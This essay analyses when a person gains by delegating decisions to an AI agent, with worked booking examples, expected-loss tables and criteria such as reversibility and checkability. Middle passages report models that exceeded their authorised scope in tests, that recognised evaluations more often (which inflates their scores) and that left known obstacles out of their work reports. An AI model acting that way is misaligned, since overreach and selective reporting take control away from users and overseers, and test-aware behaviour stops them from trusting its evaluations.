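When Alice's and Bob's values may differ, the condition for delegating is stricter. Whenever Alice would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what Bob believes and wants, Bob must also prefer it. If they disagreed about even one pair of flights, someone could construct a decision in which those flights are the options when Bob has these beliefs and values, and the choice makes no difference otherwise. Bob would pick the flight Alice thinks is worse, so she would lose by delegating.

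The proof works because it allows every decision that anyone could construct, but a travel assistant will never face most of them. If the range of decisions is narrower, Alice can tolerate some disagreement. Suppose she thinks rain is 50% likely, and she knows that Bob says 60% when it is going to rain and 40% when it isn't. She can let him decide whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, because at any price he does at least as well as she would alone. At 50 cents, he buys only when it is going to rain. At 90 cents, he never buys, which is a mistake when it is going to rain, but Alice would not have bought at that price either.

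### When capability outweighs different values

For a limited range of decisions, Herrmann and colleagues compare the average losses from Bob's choices and Alice's. Alice lists the decisions that might come up and how likely each one is. She then calculates how much she would lose on average if Bob accepted bad gambles and refused good ones, and how much she would lose through her own mistakes of the same kind. If they face the same decisions, she should delegate when the expected loss from his choices is no larger than the expected loss from hers.

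Bob may also face better decisions than Alice does. In their example, Alice can reach three boxes, worth $2, $0 and −$1.67 on average. Bob can reach those and two more, worth $2.50 and $5. They have the same beliefs and values, and neither opens a box that loses money on average. If every box within reach is equally likely to come up, Alice averages $0.67 alone and $1.90 through Bob. He could keep up to $1.23 each time, against her wishes, and she would still gain from using him. Even an agent that tried to harm her would be worth using if its worst option were better than her best.

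Greater reach can also give an agent options that its principal would not want it to use. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and OpenAI finds it hard to get this persistence without the overreach.

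### How language models differ from Bob

Herrmann and colleagues accept that real AI systems may break their assumptions, since a neural network's preferences can be circular or change with the context. For example, the order of the options strongly swayed several of the models that Wang and colleagues tested. An agent with such preferences has no settled ranking for Alice to agree with, so it can't meet the condition for delegating everything.

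Comparing averages doesn't require the agent to be rational, though. Alice only needs to know how often it chooses well in the situations she cares about, which she can learn from a record of its choices. But it is hard to get a record that reflects ordinary use. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will overstate how well it serves users. OpenAI also found that the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, so a user who relies on those reports may miss failures.

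People violate the assumptions as well, because they haven't formed a preference about every outcome. What the assistant tells a parent may also change her values, and then it is unclear whether to judge the result by her old values or her new ones.

### A worked example

Suppose the parent books several trips a year. When she books a trip herself, she matches her own preference 98% of the time but gets facts such as baggage rules and connection times right only 70% of the time. An AI matches her preference 80% of the time and gets the facts right 95% of the time. She gains 1 from a good trip, loses 1 from a factual error, and loses L from a mismatch with her preference, whether or not the facts were right.

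Her average result from booking alone is

0.98 × (0.70 − 0.30) − 0.02L = 0.392 − 0.02L.

If she delegates, it is

0.80 × (0.95 − 0.05) − 0.20L = 0.72 − 0.20L.

Delegating is better as long as L is below about 1.8. So she should let the AI book if a mismatch is a little worse than a factual error, but not if it is twice as bad.

Now suppose she reviews each booking before it becomes final. The review takes time worth 0.05 to her, and it catches three quarters of the mismatches early enough to cancel them without further loss. This leaves uncaught mismatches in 5% of bookings, so delegating is worth 0.67 − 0.05L. The limit on L rises to about 9.3.

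The same sums give the lowest match rate at which delegating is worthwhile:

| Cost of a mismatch (L) | Match rate needed without review | Match rate needed with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 58% |
| 5 | 90% | 74% |
| 10 | 94% | 81% |
| 100 | 98% | 91% |

As mismatches with a person's preferences become more harmful, an AI whose work she doesn't review has to predict those preferences almost as well as she can, however accurate it is about facts.

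These formulas assume that, for both the parent and the AI, getting the facts right is independent of matching the preference. If it isn't, the limit without review could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.3, which changes little. It matters more if mismatches are most common where they do the most harm. An AI that guesses what most travellers want will guess wrong for a traveller with a severe nut allergy, so L has to be the average harm from the mismatches that actually happen.

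The parent may also be unsure of the match rate. Suppose L is 1.5 and she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 95% or 65%. Delegating is worth 0.78 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The average is 0.42, which is more than the 0.36 she gets alone. Delegating is worth the same 0.42 at a known rate of 80%, so for a single booking only her average estimate of the rate matters.

Over many bookings, she would gain by finding out the true rate. If it turned out to be 65%, she could book for herself again, and her expected average would rise from 0.42 to 0.57. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn the rate by trial and error, sometimes delegating and sometimes not, but they warn that this works less well as the stakes rise. Trial and error is also slow. If 40 of the first 50 bookings suit her, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 67% and 89%, so she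 still wouldn't know whether it reaches the 78% she needs at this L. She also has to notice the mismatches, which people often fail to do.

She can also split the decision by letting the AI gather the facts and making the choice herself. She could then combine its 95% with her 98% and get 0.882 − 0.02L, which beats both booking alone and delegating at every value of L. This takes more of her time, and it works only if the AI reports the facts she needs, which the shopping agents tested by Saracay and colleagues often failed to do.

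### Which decisions are easier to hand over

If the parent can cancel a booking for a small fee, a mismatch she spots in time costs her no more than that fee. For decisions she can't undo, such as selling a family heirloom, a review helps only if it happens before the AI acts. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI draws the same distinction in its advice to developers. OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working, but to check with the user before any irreversible action. Developers can also let the model ask a question while it carries on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, so that asking causes less delay.

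Being able to undo a decision is of little use if nobody can tell it was wrong. In the example, the review raised the limit on L because it caught three quarters of the mismatches. If it caught only a quarter, the limit would be about 2.1 instead of 9.3, barely higher than with no review.

In the example, the AI does better on decisions that rest on facts, because it is more accurate about them. If the parent only wanted to know which of two fares includes a suitcase, for instance, her preferences would play no part, and she would average 0.40 alone and 0.90 by delegating. She does better on decisions that rest on taste, provided she has formed a preference, since otherwise there is nothing for the 98% to measure.

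Decisions that affect several people are harder because there may be no single preference to match. An AI could predict perfectly where each member of a family wants to go on holiday, but that wouldn't settle whose wish should win. An AI that serves many people can also repeat one mistake for all of them. Suppose a travel company makes 1,000 bookings at an L of 1.5, with a match rate that is either 95% or 65%. The total will be about 780 or about 60, compared with about 362 if customers booked for themselves. The company might reasonably refuse that gamble even though its average, 420, is higher.

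### Spinellis's criteria on four decisions

In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis recommends giving AI agents tasks that are bounded, observable, reversible and supported by objective checks. Limits on a task and the ability to reverse it keep L low, while observation and checks help people catch mistakes. Here is how four decisions fare:

| Decision | Bounded | Observable | Reversible | Objectively checkable |
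|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a flight | Yes, with a spending limit | Yes | Often, for a fee | Price and rules, but not comfort |
| Changing a program's code | Yes, with restricted access | Yes, line by line | Usually, unless it deletes data | Whatever the tests cover |
| Choosing whom to hire | Partly | Scores, but not always the reasons | Hardly | Only for the person hired |
| Choosing knee surgery or physiotherapy | Yes | Partly | Physiotherapy only | Recovery, but not whether it was worth the pain |

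The code change does best under this rule because an agent can work on a copy of the program, run the tests and let a programmer compare the old and new versions. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to write down. A change could pass all of them and still remove a shortcut that one department uses every day, so someone has to ask that department. Automated checks on the flight could also miss a preference nobody wrote down, though the parent can usually check the flight herself.

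The hiring choice fits the rule poorly because the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. Those applicants also have an interest in the decision and may reasonably want a person to answer for it. Spinellis would not hand over final responsibility for employment and legal judgments, safety-critical decisions or irreversible financial transactions. Under his rule, an AI could still sort applications or check qualifications, just as pilots leave well-defined phases of a flight to the autopilot.

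The knee decision is best split between the AI and the patient. The AI might estimate the chances of recovery better than the patient or her doctor, but the patient has to say whether six weeks on crutches would be worse for her than years of mild pain.

The criteria limit the harm a bad delegate can do, but they don't account for how well people would decide without it. An interviewer may be worse than an AI at predicting who will do the job well, and he can't observe the rejected applicants' careers either. If the AI fails the criteria and the employer goes back to the interviewer, hiring decisions may get worse.

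### Decisions that nobody can verify

Suppose the parent later has to choose between two schools for her child. The child will attend only one, so nobody will ever know how the other would have turned out. If an AI predicts better than parents do which school will suit a child, it seems odd to reject its advice because nobody can verify the choice. Nobody can verify the parent's choice either, and the child is better off with the more accurate predictor.

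It is hard to know whether the AI is more accurate. The evidence has to come from other decisions whose results somebody could check, and these may differ from the decision at hand. For example, schools record exam results but seldom record whether a shy child made friends. An AI that predicts exam results very well may predict friendships no better than the parent, who has watched the child at birthday parties.

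People can sometimes test how accurate a set of decisions is overall, even when they can't verify any single one. Suppose an employer tosses a coin whenever an AI and an interviewer disagree about which of two applicants to hire. After a few years, it could compare how well the AI's picks and the interviewer's picks had performed. The employer would then know whose judgement to prefer, though not whether any particular rejection was a mistake. The more such comparisons favour the AI, the stronger the case for letting it decide.

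If nobody can run a comparison like this, even on similar decisions, nobody can support a claim that either the AI or people are more accurate. There is still a modest case for leaving the decision with people, because different people tend to make different mistakes, while a single widely used AI may repeat the same mistake everywhere.

### Decisions a person should keep

Some acts lose their point if somebody else decides on them. If an AI works out that a man owes his brother an apology and sends one without the man's knowledge, the brother hasn't received an apology from him, even if the wording is apt. Choosing whom to marry is similar, because part of what each partner wants is for the other to have chosen them.

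One way to handle such cases is to add the value of choosing to the calculation. If the parent lost nothing from a mismatch, delegating would be worth 0.33 more than booking for herself. If she values planning the trip at more than that, she should plan it herself. This works for holidays, gifts and other choices people like to make, and most people would give up the pleasure of choosing if the alternative were good enough.

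The rule works less well for rights. A doctor who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her, even if the operation leaves her happier, and most people would still think so if they learned that the doctor's predictions were 99% accurate. On this view, accuracy can give the patient a reason to follow advice, but no one else gains the authority to decide for her by being accurate. She may give an AI that authority herself, for instance in an advance directive, but a hospital may not do so without asking her.

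A person has no right to hand a decision to an AI when someone else is entitled to her own judgement. A juror can't let an AI cast her vote, even if it weighs evidence better than she does, because the defendant has a right to the verdict of the jurors. If a more accurate court would convict fewer innocent people, that is a serious argument for changing how courts work. Legislators could weigh it openly, but it doesn't entitle a single juror to make the change on her own.

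People also have reason to keep decisions that teach them something. Spinellis warns against delegating the thinking one is trying to develop, and cites early research linking heavy reliance on AI with weaker independent judgement. The worked example treats the parent's 70% accuracy on facts as fixed, but it might rise with practice or fall if she stopped booking trips. Her reviews might get worse too. If they caught only a quarter of the mismatches, she could no longer safely delegate many of the trips she had previously handed over.
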